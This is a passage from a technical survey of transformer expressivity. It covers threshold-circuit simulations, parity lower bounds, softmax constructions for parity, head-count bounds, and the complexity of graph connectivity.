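2. For each position j, a table outputs the value at j if j has the highest score, and zero otherwise. A second table outputs 1 or 0 to mark whether j has the highest score.
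3. Threshold circuits add up the N selected values and the N marks.
4. Another circuit divides the sum of the values by the sum of the marks.
5. A lookup table applies the feed-forward step to the results of all the heads.

For the earlier example with scores 2, 2, 0, 1 and values 1, 0, 1, 1, step 2 gives the selected values 1, 0, 0, 0 and the marks 1, 1, 0, 0. The sums are 1 and 2, so the head returns 0.5.

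The lookup tables have polynomial size only if each vector fits into O(log N) bits. Merrill and colleagues therefore use floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two. For example, the sum of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 needs no denominator larger than 8. The sum of N such numbers is only O(log N) bits longer than the numbers themselves.

With arbitrary fractions, a head could pack the whole input into one number. Suppose each 1 at position i contributes 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th prime. The input 101 then gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and we can tell from the denominator's prime factors, 2 and 5, that positions 1 and 3 contain ones. Since the feed-forward step in this model can be almost any function, Merrill and colleagues show that such a transformer could recognise every language, including undecidable ones. They present this as a reason to restrict the numbers, not as a description of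 real models.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the TC0 bound to softmax attention at log precision. If a threshold circuit of depth s can add N numbers, their circuit for a transformer with K layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)K. Each layer needs two sums of depth s, one for the softmax denominator and one for the weighted values. It also needs three lookup tables of depth 3, for the scores, the weighted values and the feed-forward step. The initial 3 is for the table that produces the input vectors. For 12 layers, the depth is 111 + 24s for any input length.

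At this precision, the numerator and denominator have only O(log N) bits between them, so a lookup table can divide them without majority gates. The long sums are the only steps that AC0 circuits cannot perform.

### Adding and dividing with majority gates

A threshold circuit adds many numbers by counting the ones in each binary column. Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3, which are 11, 01, 10, 11, 01 and 11 in binary. The right column has five ones and the left column has four, so the sum is 5 + 2 · 4 = 13. Majority gates can count all the columns in parallel, using the same constant inputs as in the parity argument.

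The circuit must then shift each column count to its proper place and add the results. It first collects the lowest bits of all the counts into one number, the next bits into another, and so on. For example, counts of 5 in the ones column and 4 in the twos column are 101 and 100 in binary, and regrouping their bits gives 1, 0 and 12, which again add up to 13. For N numbers, only about log₂ N numbers remain after regrouping. AC0 circuits can add that few, so majority gates are needed only to compute the column counts.

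To add floating-point numbers, a circuit first puts them on a common scale. At log precision, the exponents are at most polynomial in N, so scaling turns each number into an integer with polynomially many bits. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit adds these integers exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas Li and colleagues' model rounds after every addition.

Longer numbers do not fit into lookup tables, so dividing them also needs majority gates. One method expands the reciprocal as a series. For example, 3 = 4(1 − 1/4), so 1/3 = 1/4 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …). A circuit can compute the powers in parallel and add them, and the number of terms needed grows only in proportion to the number of correct bits. The powers require long products, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform TC0 circuits can compute these. Truncated series also give square roots and exponentials.

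### Uniform circuits and higher precision

Later proofs strengthened the TC0 bound. Strobl (2023) obtained uniform circuits for average-hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. Chiang (2024) removed the log-precision limit in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*.

| Proof | Attention | Numbers | Condition on the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
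| Merrill and colleagues | average-hard | floating point, O(log N) bits | none |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* | softmax | O(log N) bits | a machine with logarithmic memory constructs them |
| *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* | average-hard | O(log N) bits | the same |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* | softmax | O(log N) bits | a machine can answer any question about a gate in O(log N) time |
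| Chiang | average-hard | exact fractions | the same |
| Chiang | softmax | polynomially many bits | the same |

To meet the O(log N) time limit, Merrill and Sabharwal give each component of the transformer a block of gates whose size is the same power of two for every component. A machine can then find which block a gate belongs to by dropping the last bits of the gate's number.

This stricter condition yields an impossibility result that does not depend on any conjecture. Eric Allender proved that circuits of this kind cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, so log-precision transformers cannot compute it either. In graph terms, the permanent counts the ways to pair off two equal-sized groups of vertices along the edges between them. The result does not separate TC0 from P, since nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent.

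Chiang's theorem for exact fractions covers average-hard transformers with rational weights and no layer normalisation. Adding N fractions can multiply all their denominators together, so each layer may increase the length of the numbers by a factor of N. After a fixed number of layers, the length is still polynomial, and TC0 circuits can compute with numbers of that length. This does not contradict the construction with primes, because Chiang's transformers use ordinary feed-forward steps with fixed weights, which cannot apply an arbitrary function to the packed input.

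Exact softmax attention involves irrational numbers, so Chiang shows that TC0 circuits can approximate the final output with an error as small as 2^−q(N), for any polynomial q. Every exact softmax transformer whose output stays at least that far from the boundary between yes and no is therefore in TC0. The majority head easily meets this condition, because its output is always at least 1/(2N) from a boundary set halfway between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/N. Chiang acknowledges that such high precision is far beyond practical use, but the theorem shows that these transformers stay within TC0 even without rounding.

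### What this means for AC0 lower bounds

An AC0 lower bound applies to a transformer only if AC0 circuits can simulate that transformer. They cannot simulate one that computes majority, because constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to compute majority.

The proof that connectivity lies outside AC0 therefore does not rule out that log-precision transformers with softmax attention can decide connectivity, and Rossman's bound for k-clique does not limit the size of these transformers. Both results still apply to transformers with hard attention or constant precision, under the conditions given earlier. Parity is also outside AC0, but some softmax transformers compute it.

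## Why is parity hard, and for which transformers?

Parity on a graph is the problem of deciding whether the number of edges is odd. The five-vertex example has six edges, so the answer is no, but adding or deleting any one edge makes it yes. Flipping any input bit changes the answer, whatever the values of the other bits, and this makes parity hard for shallow models.

The difficulty also depends on the input format. In a plain edge list with one token per edge, the answer is the parity of the list's length, which a model can read from a position encoding that distinguishes odd positions from even ones. With adjacency bits, the input length depends only on the number of vertices, so the model has to inspect the bits. The results below concern N such bits.

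### Random restrictions

*Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Furst, Saxe and Sipser, 1984) proved that circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity. Ajtai proved this independently. The standard proof uses random restrictions, which fix most input bits by coin tosses and leave the others free.

A restriction, which fixes some of the inputs at random values, usually makes the output of a wide gate constant. If seven of the ten inputs to an OR gate are fixed this way, at least one of them is 1 with probability 127/128, and the gate then outputs 1 whatever the other three are. Parity still depends on every free bit after a restriction. If the seven fixed bits contain an even number of ones, the parity of all ten bits equals the parity of the three free ones, and if they contain an odd number, it is the opposite.

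Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* uses this contrast to prove a nearly optimal lower bound. The proof removes one level of the circuit at a time, starting with the level next to the inputs.

1. A first restriction leaves only narrow gates at the bottom, because a gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a value that settles its output.
2. Suppose that each second-level gate is now an AND of narrow ORs. After another restriction, a shallow decision tree can almost always compute its output. Such a tree reads one bit at a time and uses the values so far to choose the next bit.
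3. Each path through the tree that ends in 1 corresponds to an AND of the few bits on that path. An OR of these narrow ANDs can therefore replace the second-level gate.
4. The third-level gates are also ORs, so the two adjacent levels of ORs merge, and the circuit loses a level.

Step 2 is Håstad's switching lemma. Beame (2008), in *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits*, gives a version with explicit numbers. If the narrow gates read at most r bits each and the restriction leaves ℓ of the N bits free, the probability that the remaining function needs a tree of depth s or more is below (8ℓr/(N−ℓ))^s. For N = 1,000,000, ℓ = 1,000 and r = s = 10, this is less than one in 90 billion, so some restriction works for all of a billion gates.

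After h − 2 rounds, a circuit of depth h has only two levels, for example an OR of narrow ANDs. If one of these ANDs outputs 1, the circuit outputs 1, and it still does after flipping a free bit that is not an input to that AND. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two inputs.

Each round divides the number of free bits by roughly log S, where S is the number of gates, and each remaining bottom gate reads about log S bits. Ignoring constants, the contradiction follows whenever N/(log S)^(h−2) exceeds log S. This gives Håstad's bound of 2^Ω(N^(1/(h−1))) gates, where Ω means "at least a positive constant times".

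Beame's constant in the exponent is 1/17. A graph with 1,415 vertices has about a million adjacency bits, so a depth-three circuit that computes their parity needs at least 2^(1000/17) gates, or about 5 × 10^17. At depth five, the same formula gives a lower bound of less than four gates, so for deeper circuits the bound is useful only for much longer inputs.

Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, note that the bound is optimal for parity up to the constant. A depth-three circuit can compute the parity of a million bits by computing the parities of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits and then combining them, which takes about 2^1,010 gates. Li and Zhong also prove a lower bound of 2^Ω((N log N)^(1/(h−1))) for three functions that are harder than parity.

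Parity is also hard on average. *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* (Håstad, 2012) shows that when a circuit with S gates and depth h computes the parity of N input bits, the share of inputs it gets right exceeds the share it gets wrong by at most 2^(−Ω(N/(log S)^(h−1))). A polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth therefore does hardly better than guessing on random graphs in which each pair of vertices has an edge with probability one half.

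Random-restriction proofs work upwards from the inputs. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) proves essentially the same bound by starting at the output gate and following a path down to an input. Working on its own, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the first top-down proof for all depths, with a weaker bound. Korten then improved the bound and, with the model's help, brought it to the optimal form.

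### Hard attention

AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, and they can simulate transformers with hard attention or constant precision, so neither kind of transformer can compute parity. Hahn had already proved the hard-attention case in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), without using circuits. The existing circuit proofs did not seem to extend to networks with real-valued vectors, so Hahn built a new restriction argument around attention scores.

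Hahn's first theorem applies to any hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads. For any fraction below one, such as 99 per cent, and any sufficiently large input length N, one can leave that fraction of the bits free and fix the rest so that the output depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with N. When more than c bits are free, the output does not depend on at least one of them, so flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output.

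The simplest case is a single head that scores every 1 above every 0 and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position. If the first bit is 1, the head copies the first position whatever the other bits are. In general, Hahn ranks the positions for each head by the highest score each position could reach. If a position near the top of this ranking has the value that gives it its highest score, the head never attends to any position ranked below it.

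Different heads may require different bits to be fixed, and every position has its own heads. Hahn uses a random choice of bits to show that fixing a small fraction of the input can work for all the heads in a layer. Each vector after the first layer then depends on a bounded number of input bits, so the proof can treat these vectors as the new input and repeat the argument for the next layer.

The argument does not apply to every problem that depends on the whole input. A hard-attention transformer can check whether a graph is complete, meaning that every pair of vertices has an edge. One head attends to a 0 among the adjacency bits if there is one, and the model then outputs no. Fixing a single bit to 0 settles this question, but parity remains undecided until every bit is fixed.

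### Why softmax attention loses confidence

For softmax attention, Hahn proved that changing one input bit before the final position, where the model gives its answer, changes the final vector by only O(1/N), with a constant that depends on the model's weights.

If all attention scores lie between −1 and 1, softmax gives no position a weight above e²/N, where N is the number of positions. For a million positions, that is about 7.4 millionths. Changing one input bit therefore has little effect on any head's average. In the next layer, the vector at the changed position may differ a lot, but its weight is again small, and the vectors at all other positions differ only slightly. If the number of layers is fixed and the feed-forward steps can magnify small differences only by a bounded factor, the total effect remains O(1/N).

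Adding or removing one edge changes the parity of a graph's edge count. The model must therefore assign almost the same probability to "odd" for the graphs before and after the change, and for long inputs both probabilities approach one half. Hahn measures this with cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. As N grows, the model does no better than a coin toss, which has a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

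But a model can satisfy Hahn's bound and still make no mistakes if it gives "odd" a probability of 0.5 + 1/N when the number of edges is odd and 0.5 − 1/N when it is even. Its confidence is low, but its answer depends only on whether that probability is above or below one half. Hahn acknowledged that the result does not limit accuracy. He also pointed out that a proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate TC0 from NC1. Parity is in TC0, so showing that TC0 circuits can simulate softmax attention does not rule out a softmax transformer that computes parity.

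### A softmax transformer for parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) settled the question by constructing a softmax transformer that computes parity at every length. The model has two layers, two heads per layer and a width of nine. The input has an extra start token at position 0, so there are m = N + 1 positions. The encoding of position i contains i/m and a coordinate that is +1 for even i and −1 for odd i. The model works as follows, where k is the number of ones.

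1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions, which gives every position the numbers k/m and 1/m.
2. The feed-forward step at position i computes (max(0, k−i−1) − 2 max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1))/m. This is 1/m if i = k and 0 otherwise, so it marks the position whose number equals the count.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more to even positions. The model subtracts the second head's average of the marks from the first head's. The difference s is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.
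4. The output probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is above one half exactly when k is odd.

A graph with six vertices has 15 adjacency bits, so m = 16. If it has seven edges, step 2 marks position 7 with the value 1/16. In step 3, the two heads can give this position weights of about 0.110 and 0.015, so s is about 0.006 and the output probability is 0.5015. With eight edges, the probability would be 0.4985.

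For even m, s is ±2 tanh(c)/m², where the constant c > 0 (1 in the example) controls how strongly the heads' attention is weighted toward odd or even positions. For odd m, the formula is more complicated because there are more even positions than odd ones, but the sign is still correct. With a million positions and c = 1, s is about 1.5 × 10^−12. Chiang and Cholak implemented the model and found that it had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its cross-entropy approached 1 bit, as Hahn's theorem predicts.

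Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that reduces the final vector to (s, −s, 0, …, 0). As with majority, normalisation then keeps only the sign of s. The output layer can multiply the result by a constant large enough to make the cross-entropy as small as desired at every length. This avoids Hahn's bound because exact normalisation can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to a fixed size.

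The small constant ε that software adds to the variance limits this magnification. With ε = 10^−5, normalisation can multiply a vector by at most 316, so an s of 1.5 × 10^−12 remains below 5 × 10^−10 and Hahn's bound applies again. Chiang and Cholak found that normalisation with ε lowered the cross-entropy, which still approached 1 bit as the strings grew longer. They also could not train a transformer to learn parity, although suitable weights exist.

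The position encoding i/m, where i is the position and m is the input length, requires every position to have access to m, which language models that read from left to right do not provide. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives a three-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on i, but every position must be able to attend to the whole input.

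Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, remove this requirement too, but use a fourth layer. Their model works with or without left-to-right attention and does not use layer normalisation. Its final attention step puts nearly all the weight on a position whose number equals a count of ones, and returns almost exactly +1 or −1, depending on whether that number is even or odd. The first layer splits the input into a fixed number of strings to keep these counts small relative to N, and the last feed-forward step combines the strings' parities.

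This model makes high-confidence predictions at any length because its attention scores grow with N, a case that Hahn's bound does not cover. The scores can grow because the position encoding includes terms such as i^10. These terms grow only polynomially, but i^10 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number shortly after position 7,000.

### How many heads a single layer needs

All these constructions have at least two layers, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one is not enough. Their theorem covers softmax transformers with a fixed width, a fixed number of heads and a feed-forward step of fixed size, even with unlimited precision and any position encodings. They compare average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity has an average sensitivity of N, while a one-layer transformer has at most √N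 times a power of log N.

The proof fixes the last bit, so each term in the numerator or denominator of a head's attention formula depends on only one input bit. Each coordinate of the head's output is then a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The feed-forward step and the final comparison amount to a fixed number of tests of whether a polynomial of fixed degree is positive, zero or negative. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits how often changing one bit can alter the result of such a test.

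The bound is nearly tight because one head can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is also proportional to √N. For a million bits, average sensitivity is about 800 for majority and a million for parity.

A single layer can compute parity if its size grows with the input length N. One head can compute the fraction of ones, and a feed-forward network with N hidden units can compare the count with 1, 2, …, N and combine the results with alternating signs. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows a tradeoff between the number of heads and the complexity of the function that converts their output into the answer. If the layer has h heads and this function is a ratio of polynomials of degree p, then hp ≥ N/4.

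In Hsu's model, the query depends on the last bit, so each head is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2. Combining h heads and applying the final function gives a ratio of degree at most 2hp. By an earlier theorem, a ratio whose sign gives the parity of N bits must have degree at least N/2, so hp must be at least N/4. With p = 1, computing the parity of 1,000 bits requires at least 250 heads, however wide the vectors are.

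*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) sharpens this for a model with a polynomial final step and no position encodings. Such a model can compute the parity of N bits if and only if the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial is at least N. For 100 bits, ten heads and a polynomial of degree ten are enough.

For a layer with no feed-forward step and a linear final step, the exact number is N heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that N heads can compute the parity of N bits and N − 1 heads cannot, at any width or precision. The case of one head and two bits shows why. Multiplying the model's score by the head's positive denominator does not change its sign, and leaves a function of the form F(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁) + v(x₂). Therefore

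F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.

Suppose the model outputs "even" when F ≥ 0 and "odd" when F < 0. To compute parity, F(0,0) and F(1,1) must be at least zero, and F(0,1) and F(1,0) must be negative. The alternating sum F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) would then be positive, which is impossible because it is always zero. With N − 1 heads, clearing the denominators gives a sum of products of N − 1 factors, each of which depends on at most one bit. Every product is therefore independent of at least one of the N bits, so the alternating sum is again zero.

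With N heads, the score can change sign each time k, the number of ones, increases by one. For two bits, one head can contribute (k + 4.75)/(k + 1) and the other −8.75/(k + 2).

| Number of ones, k | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 4.750 | 2.875 | 2.250 |
| Second head | −4.375 | −2.917 | −2.188 |
| Sum | 0.375 | −0.042 | 0.063 |
| Answer | even | odd | even |

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) independently obtained the same number in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, using a machine-checked proof derived by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their theorem covers every function that depends only on k, the number of ones. Such a function needs one head for each time its answer changes as k rises from 0 to N. Majority needs one head, and testing whether exactly half of the bits are 1 needs two. Parity for a graph with 100 vertices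 needs 4,950.

A second layer removes the need for so many heads because the comparisons can be spread across positions. In Chiang and Cholak's model, the first layer gives every position the count, and each position then compares the count with its own position number. The N positions thus replace the N hidden units that a single layer would need.

| Model | Can it compute parity? | Source of the result |
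|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, fixed layers and heads, any precision | no | Hahn |
| Softmax attention at constant precision, rounding after every addition | no | Håstad's bound and the AC0 simulation |
| One softmax layer of fixed size, any precision | no | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |
| One softmax layer without a feed-forward step | only with at least N heads | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Two softmax layers, position encoding i/m | yes, but confidence falls with length | Chiang and Cholak |
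| The same with an extra layer and exact layer normalisation | yes, with high confidence at every length | Chiang and Cholak |
| Four softmax layers, position encodings that grow with i | yes, with high confidence at large lengths | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |

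## Can a constant-depth transformer decide whether a graph is connected?

Whole-graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether paths join all the vertices of a graph, and st-connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two given vertices, s and t. Transformers confined to AC0 can solve neither problem, and the proof does not rely on a conjecture. For transformers that can count, the same conclusion depends on an unproven separation between complexity classes. The proofs of most of these results use graphs drawn as rows of vertices.

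### Two rows encode parity

Furst, Saxe and Sipser, who proved that parity is outside AC0, also showed that st-connectivity is at least as hard as parity. The link can be shown by turning a string of N bits into a graph with two rows of N + 1 vertices each, in columns 0 to N. Two edges join column i−1 to column i. They run from top to top and from bottom to bottom if bit i is 0, and they cross if bit i is 1. The vertex s is the top vertex of column 0, and t is the top vertex of column N.

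Each vertex has at most one edge to its left and one to its right, so a path that starts at s can only continue to the right. It changes rows once for every 1 in the string and therefore ends at t exactly when the number of 1s is even.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, the path from s crosses to the bottom row in column 1, stays there in column 2 and crosses back to the top row in column 3, where it reaches t. The string has two ones, so its parity is even. If the middle bit were also 1, the path would end at the bottom of column 3, so s and t would not be connected.

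A circuit for st-connectivity can therefore compute parity. Each adjacency bit of the two-row graph is a constant, an input bit, or a negated input bit, so the conversion needs only NOT gates at the inputs. The graph has n = 2N + 2 vertices, so Håstad's bound for parity implies that deciding st-connectivity at depth h takes at least 2^Ω(n^(1/(h−1))) gates. This grows faster than any polynomial, so st-connectivity is outside AC0.

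The two-row graph always consists of two separate paths, so it is never connected. Adding one edge between the top vertices of columns 0 and N, and another between the bottom vertices, makes connectivity depend on parity. If the parity is even, the graph becomes two cycles of N + 1 vertices each. If it is odd, the graph becomes a single cycle through all 2N + 2 vertices. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 give two cycles of four vertices, and 1, 1, 1 give one cycle of eight. Whole-graph connectivity is therefore outside AC0 too.

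Every vertex in these closed graphs has exactly two edges, so degrees and edge counts can't be used to tell whether a graph is connected. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same contrast in a benchmark called the cycle task. The input is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two cycles of n vertices, and the model has to decide whether two marked vertices are connected. The closed two-row graphs are instances of this task when the marked vertices are the top and bottom of column 0, so the cycle task is also outside AC0.

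These bounds imply that hard-attention transformers, and constant-precision transformers that round after every addition, cannot decide connectivity, whether the graph is given as adjacency bits or as an edge list.

The two-row graphs don't establish a limit on transformers that can count, because parity is in TC0. Proving a limit on TC0 would require graphs that encode a harder problem than parity.

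### Five rows encode every problem in NC1

The graph has five rows, numbered 1 to 5. Between neighbouring columns, five edges connect the rows according to a permutation, so each row on the left leads to a different row on the right. For each gap between columns, one input bit selects one of two permutations. The same bit may control many gaps.

Barrington (1986) proved in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* that such a graph can represent any circuit of two-input gates, with at most 4^d gaps for a circuit of depth d. An NC1 circuit has depth at most c log₂ N for some constant c, so the graph needs at most N^(2c) gaps, which is polynomial in N.

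The proof uses five-cycles, permutations that move all five rows around a single loop. For example, (12345) sends row 1 to row 2, row 2 to row 3 and so on, and row 5 back to row 1. Barrington works up from the inputs, building a stretch of graph for each gate. The overall effect of this stretch is a chosen five-cycle if the gate outputs 1, while every row leads back to itself if the gate outputs 0.

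1. An input bit needs one gap, with the five-cycle for 1 and straight edges for 0.
2. Renumbering the rows within a stretch turns its five-cycle into any other five-cycle, without adding gaps.
3. For a NOT gate, the last gap also applies the inverse of the five-cycle. The stretch now has no overall effect if the original gate outputs 1, and applies the inverse five-cycle if it outputs 0.
4. For an AND gate with inputs x and y, four stretches follow one another. They apply a if x = 1, b if y = 1, the inverse of a if x = 1, and the inverse of b if y = 1.
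5. An OR gate is a combination of AND and NOT gates.

In step 4, if x or y is 0, two of the four stretches do nothing and the other two cancel. If both are 1, the four together give aba⁻¹b⁻¹, read from left to right. With a = (12345) and b = (13542), this equals (13254), another five-cycle, so the next gate can use it in the same way.

For the AND of two single bits, the graph has five columns and 25 vertices. Let s be the vertex in row 1 of column 0 and t the vertex in row 3 of column 4. The table lists the row that the path from s passes through in each column.

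| x | y | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The path reaches t only if both bits are 1. Each further level of gates multiplies the length by at most four. A balanced tree of AND and OR gates over 1,024 inputs has depth 10, so its graph needs at most 4^10 gaps, or about a million.

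Whole-graph connectivity is just as hard. If an edge joins the two ends of each row, the graph forms a single cycle when the circuit outputs 1, and five separate cycles when it outputs 0, because each row then leads back to itself. The graph is therefore connected exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

Each adjacency bit again depends on at most one input bit. A TC0 circuit for either version of connectivity could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. TC0 circuits can simulate log-precision transformers, so TC0 would also equal NC1 if such a transformer could decide connectivity on all graphs. The proof that it cannot therefore assumes TC0 ≠ NC1, which most theorists believe.

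Barrington's theorem refuted a conjecture by Borodin and colleagues that programs of this kind with any fixed number of rows would need exponential length to compute majority. They expected this because a fixed number of rows cannot store a running count. Barrington illustrated the intuition with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed set of symbols, sees one input square at a time and cannot count. The theorem shows that the chimpanzee could still decide majority by following a polynomially long list of instructions.

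Five is the smallest number of rows for which the construction works. With two rows, the only permutations are "straight" and "cross", and their order does not matter, so the four stretches for an AND gate always cancel. With three rows, aba⁻¹b⁻¹ can only leave the rows in place or rotate them. The order of rotations does not matter either, so the construction fails at the next level of gates. With four rows, it fails one level later. Barrington proved that an AC0 circuit with added gates that count modulo a fixed number can follow the paths in all these cases. A TC0 circuit can do such counting, so it can solve the problem for up to four rows.

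Abbe and colleagues prove a result about training with a three-row layered graph whose vertex labels show each vertex's column. A TC0 circuit can solve that problem, so something other than the TC0 limit must make it hard for a trained model.

The five-row problem is in NC1, because a circuit can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, as in the balanced tree for parity. Connectivity may be harder than NC1, but proving this would require graphs whose number of rows is not fixed.

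### Undirected graphs belong to L, directed graphs to NL

A reduction rewrites each instance of one problem as an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. The st-connectivity problem is complete for L on general undirected graphs and for NL on general directed graphs.

*Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space* by Cook and McKenzie (1987) proves hardness for undirected graphs. The proof starts with any deterministic machine with logarithmic memory and a fixed input. A configuration records the machine's state, memory and head positions in O(log N) bits, so there are polynomially many configurations. Each vertex of the graph is a configuration with a time stamp, which ensures that the machine never returns to the same vertex, and an arrow runs from each vertex to its successor.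 The machine accepts if and only if the arrows lead from the starting vertex s to the accepting vertex t.

The directions of the arrows are unnecessary. Once any arrow out of t is removed, each vertex has at most one outgoing arrow and there are no cycles, so the graph is a collection of trees. In each tree, all arrows lead towards the one vertex with no outgoing arrow. In t's tree that vertex is t, so if s is in the same tree, following the arrows from s ends at t. The undirected graph therefore has a path between s and t exactly when the directed graph has a path from s to t.

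Cook and McKenzie left open whether undirected connectivity itself belongs to L. An ordinary search needs too much memory. A random walk stores only the current vertex and a step counter, and with high probability it visits every reachable vertex in a polynomial number of steps. But L does not allow randomness. Reingold (2004), in *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space*, solved the problem without randomness by changing the graph so that short walks are enough.

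1. The algorithm first gives every vertex the same fixed number of edges.
2. It then adds a direct edge for every walk of some fixed length. This shortens distances but increases the number of edges at each vertex.
3. It replaces each vertex with a small, well-connected graph called an expander. This brings the number of edges per vertex back down and preserves most of the improvement.
4. After O(log n) repetitions of steps 2 and 3, any two connected vertices are within O(log n) steps of each other. The algorithm tries all walks of that length from s.

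Each step has a fixed number of choices, so there are only polynomially many walks to try, and each takes O(log n) bits to describe. The algorithm recomputes edges of the intermediate graphs when needed instead of writing the graphs out, and each repetition adds only a constant amount of memory.

If connectivity were in TC0, Cook and McKenzie's reductions on their own would show only that L = NC1, because they may use NC1 circuits. The five-row graphs show that NC1 would also equal TC0, so TC0 would equal L. Undirected connectivity is therefore outside uniform TC0 if and only if TC0 ≠ L. This is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1 or NC1 ≠ L, because either of those would imply it.

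*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) relies on an assumption of this form, that TC0 does not contain L. The problem is to decide which of two vertices, t₁ or t₂, is connected to a vertex s, given that exactly one of them is. The two-row graphs satisfy this guarantee if t₁ and t₂ are the two vertices in the last column. Under the assumption, constant-depth transformers of limited precision cannot solve the problem, even by majority vote over polynomially many runs, because a threshold circuit can also compute the vote.

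Directions matter when a vertex can have several outgoing arrows. In the graph with arrows s → a, b → a and b → t, no directed path leads from s to t, but the undirected graph has the path s, a, b, t. A deterministic machine cannot produce this graph because b has two successors, but a nondeterministic machine can. The same construction therefore shows that directed st-connectivity is NL-hard. The problem is also in NL, and so NL-complete, because a machine can guess the next vertex at each step and remember only the current vertex and the number of steps.

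| Graphs | Complete for | What a uniform TC0 solution would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows, columns known | equivalent to parity | nothing new; TC0 circuits can solve it |
| Five rows, columns known | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Undirected graphs | L | TC0 = L |
| Directed graphs | NL | TC0 = NL |

An undirected graph can be treated as a directed graph with an arrow in each direction for every edge, so directed connectivity is at least as hard to decide. The proof that constant-depth transformers cannot decide it assumes only that TC0 ≠ NL. Savitch's algorithm, which uses the least memory of any known general deterministic algorithm for the directed problem, still uses memory proportional to (log n)².

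Some papers on transformers do not separate directed from undirected connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, define graph connectivity as whether a graph has a path from s to t, and describe it as complete for logarithmic-space machines, which is correct for undirected graphs. Later they write that NC1 circuits cannot solve graph connectivity unless NC1 = NL, which is the condition for directed graphs. For undirected graphs, the condition is NC1 = L. Their conclusion that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve the problem under common conjectures holds in both cases, but each case depends on a different conjecture.

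### Short paths

Connectivity is much easier to decide if the path has to be short. To find a path of length at most k, a circuit can try every sequence of k − 1 intermediate vertices. One AND gate per sequence checks that all k edges exist, and a single OR gate combines the results. If each vertex also counts as adjacent to itself, the circuit finds shorter paths too. It has depth two and about n^(k−1) gates (about a million for 1,000 vertices and k = 3), so the problem is in AC0 for any fixed k.

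Greater depth reduces the number of gates. A circuit can first find all pairs of vertices within a short distance t, treat them as the edges of a new graph, and repeat. The table gives the number of gates for k = 64.

| Rounds | Distance t covered in each round | Depth | Gates, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | n^63 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | n^9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | n^5 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | n^3 |

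In general, a circuit of depth d can solve the problem with n^O(k^(2/d)) gates. Chen, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) proved in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity* that this is close to the best possible. Any circuit of depth d needs at least n^Ω(k^(1/d)/d) gates for k up to n^(1/5), and at least n^Ω(k^(1/(5d))/d) gates for larger k, up to n.

At constant depth, the exponent in these bounds grows whenever k grows with n, however slowly. Finding paths of length at most k is therefore in AC0 if k is fixed, but not if k grows without limit. Miklós Ajtai first proved the negative result in 1989, but gave no explicit bound on the number of gates.

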